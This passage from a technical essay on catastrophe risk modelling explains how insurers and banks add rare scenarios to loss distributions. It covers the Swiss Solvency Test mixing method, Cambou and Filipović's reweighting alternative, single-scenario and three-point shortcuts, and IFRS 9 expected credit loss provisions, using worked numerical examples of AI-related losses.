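A 5% weight on a severe scenario for next year can be checked against only one outcome, and most likely the scenario will not occur. If it doesn't, the evidence will only slightly favour a weight of 5% over one of 10%, because the first implied a 95% chance of that outcome and the second 90%. After ten years without the scenario, the evidence would favour the lower weight by a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Telling the two weights apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction would take about 290 independent years, and telling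 1% from 2% would take about 1,550. If the same scenario holds for decades, the years are not independent, and even a long record counts as little more than one observation.

Analysts can gather more outcomes by testing the same experts on many unrelated questions. Morgan similarly recommends that agencies measure the past errors of official energy forecasts and use them to put bounds on new ones. Testing small probabilities still takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives each of 100 events a 1% probability, two or more will occur 26% of the time, so two occurring would not be surprising. A good score also shows only that the expert is reliable on the kind of question tested. Nobody has a large set of resolved questions about unprecedented disasters, so evidence of the expert's skill at setting the weights that matter most to the tail has to come from subjects where disasters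 are smaller and more common.

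## Adding rare scenarios to an existing loss model: the Swiss Solvency Test

Insurers usually start with one statistical model of next year's losses, built for ordinary years, rather than a list of scenarios that each have their own loss forecast. They want to add a few rare disasters that the model leaves out. In the mid-2000s the Swiss insurance regulator gave them a standard way to do this and set most of the scenario weights itself.

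The method was part of the Swiss Solvency Test, which determines how much capital an insurer must hold. The required capital is the expected shortfall (ES) for the worst 1% of outcomes over one year, plus a margin for the cost of capital while existing policies run off. Luder (2005), in *Swiss Solvency Test in Non-life Insurance*, says the scenarios are meant to cover risks missing from the model and to correct optimism in parts of it. For example, the model used a normal distribution for market movements, which probably makes large crashes too rare.

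The Federal Office of Private Insurance's *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) lists the scenarios, including these:

| Scenario | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Flu pandemic with 42,000 deaths in Switzerland | 1% |
| Explosion at a chemical factory | 0.5% |
| Bus accident on a works outing | 0.5% |
| Shares and property fall by 30%, interest rates rise by 3 points | 0.5% |
| Mortality falls twice as fast as expected | 0.5% |
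| Global deflation | 0.1% |
| Repeat of a past market crisis, such as the 1987 crash | 0.1% for each of six |

These are mostly round numbers, and the office doesn't explain how it derived them. An exception is the default of an insurer's reinsurers (the firms that insure insurers). Its weight is a 10% chance of a market-wide downgrade, multiplied by the reinsurers' average default probability after the downgrade. If they were all then rated BBB, the weight would be 10% of 0.34%, or 0.034%.

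The office warned that adding a scenario to the capital calculation would count its risk twice if the model already covered it. Insurers had to work out the cost of a mass panic in a football stadium, but they did not add it because the model already covered accidents that affect the whole market, in which each insurer pays according to its market share. The bus accident was different because one insurer might cover all 50 passengers.

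### How the method works

The insurer first calculates the distribution of its losses in a normal year, when none of the scenarios occurs. For each scenario, it estimates the average extra loss. It then makes a copy of the normal-year distribution, shifted by that amount. If an explosion costs 100 million francs, every possible result for the year becomes 100 million worse. Finally, the insurer mixes the shifted copies by probability, giving the remaining weight to the normal year:

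F(x) = p₀F₀(x) + p₁F₀(x − s₁) + p₂F₀(x − s₂) + …

Here F₀ is the normal-year distribution, s₁ is the extra loss in the first scenario and p₁ is that scenario's probability. The weight of a normal year, p₀, is 100% minus the other weights. This makes the set of scenarios exhaustive, with the normal year as the catch-all, but any disaster missing from the list has only the probability the original model gives it.

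Adding an independent extra loss S to the model's loss L gives the same distribution. S is zero in a normal year, s₁ in the first scenario, s₂ in the second, and so on. An insurer that already simulates its losses can therefore draw S independently in each run and add it to the simulated loss.

Cambou and Filipović (2013), in *Scenario Aggregation*, prove that the new ES must lie between two bounds:

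ES(L) + E(S) ≤ ES(L + S) ≤ ES(L) + ES(S)

E(S) is the expected extra loss. The lower bound holds because scenarios are as likely in the original model's worst 1% of years as in any others. They therefore add E(S) on average in those years, which brings the average total loss to ES(L) + E(S). The average over the worst 1% of years for the total loss must be at least that high. The upper bound holds because, in any 1% of years, the model's loss cannot average more than ES(L) and the extra loss cannot average more than ES(S).

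Suppose ES(L) is 100 and the only scenario has a 1% probability and costs 50. Then E(S) is 0.5 and ES(S) is 50, so the result lies between 100.5 and 150. The exact value depends on the shape of the model's distribution. The next table assumes a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

| Cost of a 1% scenario | Lower bound | New ES | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100.5 | 102.9 | 150 |
| 100 | 101 | 119 | 200 |
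| 200 | 102 | 201 | 300 |
| 500 | 105 | 500 | 600 |

A scenario costing 50 adds little because most scenario years still have smaller losses than the model's own worst years. At a cost of 500, the worst 1% consists almost entirely of scenario years, in which the model's loss averages zero. Reaching the upper bound would require the scenario to occur in exactly the years that were already the worst, which cannot happen if the scenario is independent of the model's loss.

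### Two scenarios in one year

The formula treats the scenarios as incompatible, although a pandemic and a factory explosion can happen in the same year. Luder says that the probability of two scenarios in one year is greater than zero and that the regulator neglects it for simplicity. The Federal Office of Private Insurance argues that this is acceptable because the scenarios are few and rare.

If the scenarios are independent, that defence is reasonable. A life insurer had to include twelve scenarios with fixed probabilities, which add up to 3.7%. The chance of two or more in the same year would be about 0.06%, a small part of the worst 1%. It is much less reasonable if one disaster makes another likely. Suppose two scenarios each have a 1% probability and cost 100:

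| Relationship | Chance of both | Expected extra loss | ES of the extra loss, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 2 | 100 |
| Independent | 0.01% | 2 | 101 |
| Always together | 1% | 2 | 200 |

Whether the disasters coincide affects only the tail, as with joint hazards generally, and the tail is twice as severe if they always coincide. The regulator partly addressed this problem by including each disaster's consequences in its scenario. Its pandemic scenario includes a 50% fall in transport and tourism shares and a 25% fall in bank shares. But an insurer could not combine the pandemic scenario with the separate financial distress scenario, in which a quarter of customers also cancel their policies.

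### What a fixed shift leaves out

Luder justifies the shift by arguing that a disaster does not change the year's other random events. He accepts that this is an approximation. A huge insurance loss might disturb the capital markets, for example, though he reports the argument that such effects fade considerably within a year. The Federal Office of Private Insurance also concedes that a scenario could change the shape of the distribution as well as its position.

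A bigger omission is uncertainty about the scenario's cost. The shift uses only the average cost, which is adequate for a bus with 50 passengers but not for a broadly defined disaster. In the running example, suppose the analysts have a model that covers only the mild and middle scenarios, in their original proportions, and add the severe scenario by the Swiss method. The severe scenario's mean loss is $79 billion higher than the model's, so they shift the model's distribution by that amount and give the shifted copy a weight of 5%.

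| | Severe scenario's own forecast | Fixed shift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 99% VaR | 118 | 84 |
| ES, worst 1% | 233 | 93 |
| Chance of a loss above 100 | 1.25% | 0.14% |

Both versions use the same weights and have the same mean, but the fixed shift removes most of the tail. Analysts can avoid this by replacing the shifted copy with a loss forecast made for the scenario, which leaves the rest of the method unchanged. They could also split the severe scenario into several, each with its own cost and weight.

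### The objections of Cambou and Filipović

Cambou and Filipović object that the method raises every insurer's capital requirement, however cautious its model is. The lower bound implies this, because ES must rise whenever the expected extra loss is positive. In the normal example, doubling the spread of the model would raise an insurer's ES from 100 to 200. Adding the 1% scenario that costs 50 would still raise it further, to 201.2.

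Whether the increase is unfair depends on why the model is cautious. If the insurer has exaggerated ordinary losses to leave room for a pandemic, adding a pandemic counts it twice. If the model is cautious about car accidents and contains no pandemic, the extra capital is justified. The regulator's rule against double counting was meant to separate these cases, but some scenarios fall between them. A normal distribution of market movements already includes a repeat of the 1987 crash, but gives it too low a probability. In *Scenario Aggregation for Solvency Regulation*, a conference talk from the same year, Cambou and Filipović mention confusion among those involved about what counts as double counting.

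They also show that the method can raise capital for a scenario that causes no extreme losses. In their second case study, an insurer is exposed to interest rates and natural catastrophes. Reinsurance limits its catastrophe loss to 5, and it can gain at most 1 from each source. In one scenario, the interest-rate factor falls by more than two standard deviations. The insurer then gains 1 from interest rates and loses at most 5 from catastrophes, so its total loss cannot exceed 4, which is below the 99% VaR of about 4.1. But its average loss in the scenario is 1.32, and the Swiss method shifts the whole distribution by that amount. The shifted distribution includes losses well above 4, which are impossible in the scenario.

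This is a real flaw, but the case study uses too large a shift. In their talk, Cambou and Filipović define the extra loss as the scenario's average minus the overall average, but the case study uses the scenario's average itself. The overall average is about 0.47, so the shift should be about 0.85, which would still raise the capital requirement.

They also call the regulator's weights strongly subjective and point out that changing them from year to year could move capital requirements across the whole industry. But they accept that a regulator should give all insurers the same scenarios, and that subjective scenarios avoid the risk of choosing the wrong statistical distribution.

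### Changing the model as little as possible

Cambou and Filipović propose a different calculation. The regulator sets a minimum probability for each scenario. If the insurer's model already meets all the minimums, nothing changes. Otherwise, the insurer adjusts the model's probabilities until it does, keeping the new probabilities as close as possible to the old ones. One measure of closeness is relative entropy:

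D = q₀ ln(q₀/p₀) + q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

The model's original probabilities are p₀, p₁ and so on, and the adjusted ones are q₀, q₁ and so on. D is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more.

For scenarios that cannot occur together, the solution needs no special software. Suppose the model gives a normal year 97%, the first scenario 2% and the second 1%, while the regulator requires at least 1% for the first and 3% for the second. The insurer raises the second scenario to 3%. It then divides the remaining 97% between the other two in their original ratio of 97 to 2, multiplying both by 97/99:

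| | Model | Minimum | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 97% | none | 95.04% |
| First scenario | 2% | 1% | 1.96% |
| Second scenario | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The first scenario still meets its minimum, so the calculation is finished. If the minimum had been 2%, the insurer would have had to raise the scenario's probability from 1.96% back to 2%, leaving 95% for a normal year.

The distribution of losses within each row of the table stays the same. If the chance of a loss above 100 is 0.1% in a normal year, 5% in the first scenario and 50% in the second, the overall chance rises from 0.70% to 1.69%. The 99% VaR therefore moves from below 100 to above it.

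The method can also handle scenarios that overlap. Suppose the model puts the chance of a pandemic alone at 0.8%, a market crash alone at 1.8%, and both together at 0.2%. The regulator requires at least 2% for a pandemic and 1% for a crash. The model's total for a pandemic is only 1%, so the insurer doubles the chance of a pandemic alone to 1.6% and of both together to 0.4%. The chance of a crash without a pandemic falls slightly, to 1.78%. Raising the weight of one disaster therefore also raises the chance of the two occurring together, a combination the Swiss method leaves out.

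In the case study, giving more weight to the scenario with falling interest rates lowers the capital requirement. The added probability comes from all other outcomes, including the catastrophic ones. This result is correct if the scenario does limit the insurer's loss to 4, though a regulator might dislike it.

Cambou and Filipović also prove that, under their method, a sufficiently small change in the probabilities causes only a small change in ES. VaR can jump, as it did in the earlier example when the disaster's weight crossed 1%. When they measure the change in probabilities by relative entropy, their proof covers only losses with an upper limit. Without that limit, a tiny change in the probability of a large enough loss can change ES greatly.

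#### Where the alternative fails

The main weakness of the alternative is that it cannot add new risks to the model. If the model gives a pandemic zero probability, the insurer has no pandemic losses to give more weight. Missing risks were one of the two reasons for adding scenarios, and the Swiss method, though crude, can represent them.

The alternative also relies on the model for the size of the losses. In their talk, Cambou and Filipović assume that the regulator trusts the losses the model assigns to each state of the world and questions only the probabilities. If the model underestimates the cost of a pandemic by half, raising the pandemic's probability will not correct the error.

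Even a scenario the model contains may appear in very few simulated years. If its probability is 0.01%, a simulation of 100,000 years will include about ten such years. If the insurer raises the probability to 1%, it must count each of them about a hundred times, so the new worst 1% depends heavily on ten random results. The insurer would need to simulate many more years of that scenario before relying on the estimate.

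The method also does not remove the subjectivity that Cambou and Filipović object to, because the regulator still chooses the minimum probabilities. Analysts can sensibly use their method for scenarios that the model describes well but gives too little probability, and a mixture with a separate loss forecast for scenarios missing from the model.

Cambou and Filipović developed their proposal further in "Model Uncertainty and Scenario Aggregation", published in *Mathematical Finance*. According to *How scenario aggregation can improve risk management*, a summary from their university, EPFL, the article keeps the aim of not demanding extra capital from insurers whose models are already cautious enough. It also stresses that the adjustment should be easy to make, because running an insurer's full model can take days. Reweighting suits this aim because the insurer can reuse its simulated years,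 provided that enough of them fall in each scenario.

### When Swiss insurers add scenarios today

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator that took over insurance supervision in 2009, no longer treats mixing as the only way to include a missing scenario. Its circular *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016), which has since expired, required insurers to examine all their scenarios, but a scenario affected the capital requirement only if the model did not sufficiently reflect it. Such scenarios could enter the requirement through aggregation (mixing them into the distribution), a change to the model, or a direct addition to the required capital.

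The same circular allowed insurers to leave out or simplify risks if the combined effect changed the solvency ratio, which compares available capital with required capital, by no more than 10%. In the normal example, the 1% scenario costing 50 raises ES by 2.9%, so on its own it would fall within that limit, but the scenario costing 100 raises ES by 19% and would exceed it.

The current version of the Swiss government's Insurance Supervision Ordinance (Federal Council, 2006) includes the three options. FINMA prescribes scenarios that have a certain probability of occurring within twelve months, and insurers must add their own, particularly extreme events that affect several kinds of risk at once. If the model does not represent a scenario well enough, insurers must count it towards their required capital, and FINMA decides how. FINMA can also require this when its standard model does not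 suit an insurer, or it can have the model changed or replaced instead.

Under a newer circular (FINMA, 2024), in force since 1 September 2024, FINMA tells an insurer, where possible at least six months before its annual report is due, if it has to aggregate scenarios. FINMA therefore requires aggregation only from particular insurers whose models have a gap. It publishes the prescribed scenarios separately, as part of each year's requirements. Neither the ordinance nor the circular fixes the scenarios' weights or requires the 2006 shift formula.

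## Using one scenario in place of several

The Swiss Solvency Test reduces each disaster to its average cost, but insurers must still study every disaster separately. Analysts with a slow or expensive model often want to run it only once. They can use the most likely scenario alone, or average the inputs of all the scenarios into one, with or without a correction for the resulting error. If they can run the model once per scenario, they may keep all the scenarios but record a single loss figure for each. The table shows how these shortcuts perform in the running example (amounts in $ billion).

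| Method | Expected loss | 99th percentile | Chance of a loss above 100 | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 7.3 | 118 | 1.25% | Yes |
| Most likely scenario alone | 1.6 | 10 | 0.0002% | Only a ranking |
| Blended scenario, averaging medians | 7.3 | 46 | 0.09% | Yes |
| Blended scenario, averaging logarithms of medians | 3.0 | 19 | 0.003% | Yes |
| The same, corrected for curvature | 4.6 | none | 0.03% | Yes |
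| One mean loss per scenario | 7.3 | 82 | 0% | Yes |

Two of the shortcuts give the correct expected loss, but all of them put the chance of a loss above $100 billion at less than a tenth of its correct value. Most of them also still require choosing weights, which is difficult.

### The most likely scenario alone

The mild scenario has 70% of the weight, yet its expected loss is less than a quarter of the mixture's. Using it alone gives the other two scenarios zero weight. That may be acceptable for planning an ordinary year's work, but not for sizing a reserve fund.

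Which scenario is most likely also depends on how the analysts divide the possibilities. If they split the mild scenario into three equally probable versions, each has a weight of 23.3%. The middle scenario, with 25%, then becomes the most likely, and the estimated loss rises from $1.6 billion to $8.2 billion even though the analysts' beliefs haven't changed.

### The loss at average inputs is not the average loss

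A government that pays the part of next year's AI losses above $100 billion has an expected payment of $1.35 billion, as calculated earlier, but it would pay nothing if losses equalled their expected value of $7.3 billion. An insurer that pays losses up to $100 billion would pay $7.3 billion if losses equalled their expected value, but its expected payment is only $6.0 billion, because it doesn't pay the part of any losses above the limit.

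Jensen's inequality is the general rule behind both results. A function f is convex if its graph bends upwards, like the payment that starts at $100 billion. For any convex function,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E means the probability-weighted average. The average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average input. For a concave function, whose graph bends downwards, the inequality is reversed. The two sides are always equal only if the graph is a straight line. As an example, Bickel, Lake and Lehman (2011), in *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean*, take the square of a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The square of the mean is 0, but the mean of the squares is 1.

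A blended scenario gives the correct expected loss if the loss is proportional to the input that the analysts average. In the running example, each scenario's expected loss is 1.65 times its median, so blending the scenarios at their average median of 4.45 gives the correct expected loss of 7.3. But losses that range over several orders of magnitude are easier to handle as logarithms, and a model may well take m, the logarithm of the median, as its input. The expected loss is then 1.65 × e^m, which is convex in m. The weighted average of the three logarithms is 0.598, which gives the same distribution as the logarithmic pool, with a median of 1.8 and an expected loss of 3.0. Averaging the logarithms instead of the medians therefore cuts the estimated expected loss by more than half.

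Even on the better scale, the blended scenario's tail is far too thin, because in this example it gives the same distribution as percentile averaging, which discards the differences between scenarios. No single scale can fix this for every measure, because the expected loss and the chance of a loss above 100 depend on the median in different ways.

### Correcting for curvature

Analysts can estimate how much a blended scenario understates the expected loss by measuring how sharply the loss curve bends. The usual correction comes from a Taylor series, which approximates a curve from its slope and curvature at one point:

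E[f(X)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ) σ²

Here μ is the average input, σ² is the input's variance across the scenarios, and f″(μ) is the second derivative at μ, which measures curvature. The slope term drops out because deviations above and below the average cancel. The analyst needs the scenario weights to calculate μ and σ², but can estimate the curvature from two extra model runs, one with an input slightly above μ and one slightly below.

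In the running example, the logarithms of the medians have a variance of 1.055. The second derivative of 1.65 × e^m is the same function, so its value at the average input is also 3.0. The correction is ½ × 3.0 × 1.055, or about 1.6, which raises the estimated expected loss from 3.0 to 4.6. The correct figure is 7.3, so this removes only about a third of the error.

Adding more terms improves the estimate slowly. A third-order term raises it to 5.5 and a fourth-order term to 6.3, and the analyst has to continue to the sixth order to come within 3% of the right answer. Bickel, Lake and Lehman explain that when a polynomial approximates the curve well, the expected value is a weighted sum of the input's moments, which are the averages of its powers. The sixth-order term depends on the average sixth power of the distance from μ, and more than 99% of that average comes from the severe scenario,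 so it would be simpler to run the model for that scenario.

The correction works better when the scenarios are closer together. If the severe scenario had a median of 10 instead of 50, the blended scenario would have an expected loss of 2.8, and the correction would raise it to 3.7, compared with a true value of 4.0. The correction fails if the loss stays flat near the average input and rises steeply further away. For example, a flood causes little damage until the water passes the top of the levee, so at an average water level the curvature is close to zero and the correction adds almost nothing.

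An exceedance probability is also an average, so the same formula applies to it. The corrected chance of a loss above $100 billion is 0.03%, ten times the uncorrected figure but only about a fortieth of the true one. The formula cannot correct a percentile, because a percentile is not an average.

A better use of the variance is to widen the blended scenario. Adding 1.055 to the variance of its logarithm, which was 1, gives a lognormal with an expected loss of 5.1, a 99th percentile of 51 and a 0.26% chance of a loss above 100. The logarithm of the loss now has the correct mean and variance, but the tail is still much too thin because the scenarios are spread unevenly around their average, with two fairly close to it and the severe one far above.

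### One loss figure per scenario

Replacing each scenario with its expected loss leaves three possible losses: 1.65 with a probability of 70%, 8.24 with 25% and 82.4 with 5%. Their weighted average equals the mixture's expected loss, but the figures must be means. Analysts who describe each scenario by a typical loss are more likely to supply something close to its median, and the weighted average of the medians is 4.45, 39% too low.

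The three figures preserve the differences between scenarios but not the spread within them, while a blended scenario does the reverse. They retain only 305 of the mixture's variance of 921. They also rule out a loss above $100 billion, which has a 24% chance under the severe scenario. The ES for the worst 1% is 82, compared with 233 for the mixture. The 99% VaR is 82 for any severe weight above 1% and 8 for any weight below 1%, so it is the same at a weight of 2% as at 10%.

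This approach has a practical advantage over blending because analysts don't need the weights until the final step. They can publish the three figures and let readers apply their own weights. With little extra work, they can also add a percentile or two from each scenario, which gives a more accurate shortcut.

### Three-point approximations

A decision analyst who cannot use a full distribution often replaces it with three values, usually a low, a middle and a high percentile, each with a fixed probability. The best-known rules use different percentiles and weights. The table applies three of them to the mild scenario's distribution, a lognormal with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1. The figures for the errors in the variance come from Bickel, Lake and Lehman.

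| Rule | Percentiles | Weights | Mean | Error in variance | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | | | 1.65 | | No limit |
| Pearson-Tukey | 5th, 50th, 95th | 18.5%, 63%, 18.5% | 1.62 | −36% | 5.2 |
| Swanson | 10th, 50th, 90th | 30%, 40%, 30% | 1.56 | −60% | 3.6 |
| 25-50-25 | 10th, 50th, 90th | 25%, 50%, 25% | 1.47 | −66% | 3.6 |

The Pearson-Tukey estimate of the mean is very accurate for how little calculation it takes. Bickel and colleagues calculate that a simulation would need about 29,500 random draws to have a 95% chance of coming closer to the mean of such a lognormal, and about 2,500 to have the same chance of beating Swanson's rule.

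Pearson and Tukey designed their rule in 1965 to estimate the mean, and Roy Swanson of the oil company Exxon proposed his in a 1972 memo for the same purpose. In 1983, Keefer and Bodily suggested that analysts treat both rules as complete distributions. Using them that way distorts the tail. The Pearson-Tukey rule puts 18.5% of the probability on the 95th percentile, which losses exceed only 5% of the time. It therefore gives an 18.5% chance of a loss above 4, when the true chance is 8%, and no chance of a loss above 6, when the true chance is almost 4%.

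Matching more moments doesn't solve this problem. Gaussian quadrature, a more accurate method, chooses the values and weights of a few points to reproduce as many moments as possible. For a normal distribution, two equally likely values, one standard deviation above the mean and one below, reproduce the mean, variance and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) exactly. But this approximation includes no outcome more than one standard deviation from the mean. Bickel and colleagues warn that an approximation with the right moments may still miss particular percentiles or extreme values, so calculating exceedance probabilities from it may not be justified.

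#### How accurate the rules are in general

Hammond and Bickel (2013) made the most extensive comparison, in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*. They tested four three-point rules on about 2,800 distributions, covering a grid of values for skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). All the distributions had a mean and standard deviation of 1, so that the errors were comparable. They concluded that Pearson-Tukey is generally the best of the four for matching the mean and variance.

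All four rules tended to underestimate both the mean and the variance when the distribution had an unbounded tail. In one family of distributions with a lower limit but no upper one, the variance was on average 4.5% too low under the Pearson-Tukey rule, 17% under Swanson's rule and 30% under the 25-50-25 rule. The errors in the mean were much smaller, at 0.1%, 0.6% and 4.2% respectively.

These averages are too favourable for catastrophic losses. Hammond and Bickel's grid stopped at a skewness of 2, while a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1 has a skewness of about 6.2. That difference is large enough to explain why the Pearson-Tukey rule underestimates the variance by 36% in the running example's scenarios but only by a few per cent in the grid.

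A rule based on the 5th and 95th percentiles also requires someone to estimate them. Hammond and Bickel cite two 1980 studies in which people judged the 10th and 90th percentiles more accurately than more extreme ones. For distributions with no upper limit, they recommend giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles weights of 30.8%, 38.4% and 30.8%, which are close to Swanson's. In the mild scenario, these weights raise the estimated mean only from 1.56 to 1.58. UT Austin's *New research provides guidance to practitioners for selecting a discrete approximation method* reports that their later research found that the choice of rule matters even when the underlying distribution is inexact.

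Replacing each interval of a distribution with its mean, instead of using fixed percentiles, preserves the overall mean. Miller and Rice (1983) showed that this understates the variance, for the same reason that using one mean per scenario does. For the lognormal above, Bickel and colleagues found that the variance was 54% too low with three interval means and 37% too low with four.

#### Why low estimates survive in the oil industry

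Swanson's rule is still common in estimates of oil reserves, although it can understate the mean of a highly skewed lognormal by 45%. Robert Megill, who first published the rule, defended its low estimates as protection against uncertainty. That makes some sense for oil, where a low estimate discourages a company from paying too much for a field. But an estimate of losses that is too low encourages a government to hold too little in reserve.

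Peter Rose, another advocate, argued that oil fields in the lognormal's top 1% are much rarer than the distribution implies, so analysts should cut off the distribution there. Bickel and colleagues found that in Rose's example, with the top removed, the rule came within 1.5% of the mean but still understated the variance by 59%. Geology may justify a limit on the size of an oil field, but the same cut-off applied to disasters would remove the losses that analysts most need to estimate.

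The error grows if the quantity of interest is a convex function of the uncertain input. Bickel and colleagues valued an oil prospect with lognormal reserves. When value was proportional to reserves, the Pearson-Tukey rule underestimated the expected value by 1% and Swanson's rule by 5%. When value rose more than proportionally, the errors were 4% and 9%, because the expected value then depended on the variance of reserves as well as their mean. AI losses could behave the same way if, for instance, damage rises more than proportionally with the number of compromised systems.

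As a remedy for lognormal quantities, Bickel and colleagues recommend applying the rule to the logarithm and then calculating the mean and variance from the lognormal's formulas. This works almost perfectly if the quantity is lognormal, but the tail then comes from the assumed shape of the distribution rather than from the three points.

#### Using the rules with several scenarios

Analysts can apply a three-point rule either to each scenario or to the combined distribution. The choice makes a large difference in the running example (amounts in $ billion).

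| Method | Expected loss | 99% VaR | ES, worst 1% | Chance of a loss above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 7.3 | 118 | 233 | 1.25% |
| Pearson-Tukey in each scenario | 7.2 | 50 | 243 | 0.93% |
| Swanson in each scenario | 7.0 | 180 | 180 | 1.5% |
| Pearson-Tukey on the mixture | 5.8 | 26 | 26 | 0% |
| Swanson on the mixture | 4.3 | 12 | 12 | 0% |

Applying a rule to the mixture works badly, even for the mean, because much of the expected loss comes from a severe scenario with only a 5% probability. Hammond and Bickel also advise care with distributions that are oddly shaped or have several peaks.

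Using three points in each scenario, nine in all, is a big improvement on one figure per scenario. The expected loss is nearly right, and the chance of a loss above $100 billion has the right order of magnitude. The VaR remains unreliable because the largest losses are concentrated on a single point. Under the Pearson-Tukey rule, a loss of $259 billion has a probability of 0.93%, just too little to affect the 99% VaR. Raising the severe scenario's weight from 5% to 5.5% would take that probability above 1% and move the VaR from $50 billion to $259 billion. The ES looks accurate, but this is partly luck. The rule gives the largest point too much probability, which offsets the omission of losses above $260 billion, whose probability in the mixture is about 0.25%.

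### Bank loan provisions as a practical test

Banks make the same choice between one scenario and several when they set aside money for bad loans. IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires them to recognise expected credit losses before borrowers default. The estimate must be unbiased and must weight a range of possible outcomes by their probability, so a bank cannot use its most likely economic forecast alone.

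Georgiou and Yannacopoulos (2023), in *Probability of Default modelling with Lévy-driven Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, describe how banks sort loans into three stages. Stage 1 loans are performing normally, Stage 2 loans have become significantly riskier since the bank made them, and Stage 3 loans are in default. The provision for a Stage 1 loan covers only defaults in the next 12 months, while the provision for a Stage 2 loan covers defaults over its remaining life. A five-year loan with a 2% chance of default each year has a 9.6% chance of default over its life. A worse economic outlook can therefore raise provisions sharply by moving loans to Stage 2.

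The usual formula, as given by Alaghmandan, Arora and Streltchenko (2026), in *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses*, is:

provision = Σₖ wₖ Σₜ PV(PDₖₜ × LGDₖₜ × EADₖₜ)

PD is the probability of default in year t under economic scenario k, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt the bank fails to recover, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed at default. PV converts future losses into present values, and wₖ is the weight of scenario k. The bank calculates one expected loss per scenario and takes their weighted average, so the provision is the weighted form of the one-figure shortcut.

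The next table shows an invented example with £100 billion of loans over a single period, ignoring discounting. The weights, the default rates and the base scenario's LGD of 20% are assumptions. The other LGDs come from the Frye-Jacobs formula, which Alaghmandan and colleagues use to estimate how LGD rises with the default rate when there is no direct estimate.

| Scenario | Weight | Probability of default | Loss given default | Expected loss (£ billion) |
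|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 30% | 2% | 18.1% | 0.36 |
| Base | 30% | 3% | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| Downside | 30% | 5% | 22.8% | 1.14 |
| Severe | 10% | 12% | 29.5% | 3.54 |
| Weighted average | | 4.2% | 21.2% | 0.99 |

The base scenario alone gives a provision of £0.60 billion, which is 39% below the weighted figure. The weighted figure is higher because a crash increases loan losses much more than a boom reduces them. The severe scenario has 10% of the weight but contributes 36% of the weighted provision.

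Blending the inputs gives 4.2% × 21.2% × £100 billion, or £0.89 billion. This is about 10% too low because default rates and LGDs rise together in a bad economy, which multiplying their averages doesn't account for. Holding the LGD at the base figure of 20% in every scenario lowers the result further, to £0.84 billion. Alaghmandan and colleagues warn that assuming the same LGD in every scenario may understate a scenario's effect. They also treat the Frye-Jacobs relationship as only a substitute for direct estimates, partly because default rates and recoveries may have different causes.

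The weighted provision is adequate as an expected loss, but it does not cover the expected loss in the severe scenario. That loss is £3.54 billion, more than three times the provision, and the bank's capital has to absorb the difference. The formula also doesn't give any percentile of the loss distribution. Even the £3.54 billion is an average over the ways a severe recession might develop, so actual losses could be well above it.

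#### Different scenarios at different banks

The rule lets banks choose their own scenarios. According to Risk.net's *UK banks' ECL scenarios vary*, the four largest British high street banks differed in the number of scenarios and the economic assumptions they used, and Barclays had the widest range of outcomes. Two banks with identical loans could therefore report different provisions, and a reader would need each bank's scenarios, weights and loss in each scenario to find out why.

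Weighting also protects a bank only against events that its scenarios include. In the second quarter of 2020, Lloyds took a charge of £2.4 billion for expected credit losses, and *Dark Covid outlook pumps up Lloyds’ loan-loss reserves* attributes £1.8 billion of it to an update of the bank's economic scenarios. The new base case assumed that the British economy would shrink by 10% that year, and the bank's total provisions reached £7.2 billion, nearly double their level at the end of 2019. The size of the increase suggests that the bank had given very little weight to such a deep recession in its earlier scenarios, as one would expect before a pandemic.

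Regulators sometimes add scenarios of their own without weighting them. In 2024, Canada's banking supervisor and Quebec's financial regulator used the method of Alaghmandan and colleagues in a climate exercise. The exercise started from the banks' ordinary provisions, which already averaged several economic scenarios, and adjusted the default probabilities for each climate scenario. Subtracting the ordinary provision from the adjusted one gives a separate effect for each climate scenario. These figures are useful for comparing the scenarios, but a bank that wanted one expected climate loss would still have to give each scenario a probability.

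#### Management overlays

Banks can also change a provision without changing the model. A management overlay, or post-model adjustment, is an amount that managers add or subtract by judgement, usually for a risk the model does not yet reflect. S&P Global (2025) reported that Lloyds's impairment charge of £309 million for the first quarter of 2025 included a £100 million adjustment for the possible effects of new US tariffs. The impairment charge a year earlier was £57 million.

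Deloitte's *Much ado about nothing*, a review of British banks' first-quarter results, found that some lenders responded to new economic risks by revising their scenarios, some by changing the weights, and others by using overlays. Average provisions as a share of loans stayed broadly steady across the quarter. They were also broadly flat at the end of 2025, when Deloitte's *All clear to hold on tight the rollercoaster just set off again* reported that weights had moved towards the base and downside scenarios. Improving loan quality may have offset that change, so steady provisions are poor evidence that the scenarios have no effect.

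An overlay can have the same effect on the expected loss as a change of weights. In the invented example, moving one percentage point of weight from the base scenario to the severe one adds about £29 million, so an overlay of £100 million is equivalent to moving 3.4 points. Managers who propose an overlay could report the equivalent weight, because a severe weight of 13.4% is easier to question than an unexplained £100 million.

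Overlays are quick, which matters because supervisors want banks to recognise deteriorating loans early. Timely recognition of changes in credit risk was one of the main concerns in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025), a letter from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority to banks' finance chiefs. But an overlay can count a risk twice if the model's downside scenario already includes it, as happened when Swiss insurers added scenarios. An overlay also contains no information about the tail. A £100 million overlay could represent a 50% chance of losing £200 million or a 1% chance of losing £10 billion, and a bank would need far more capital for the second.

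## Estimates and decisions without fixed weights

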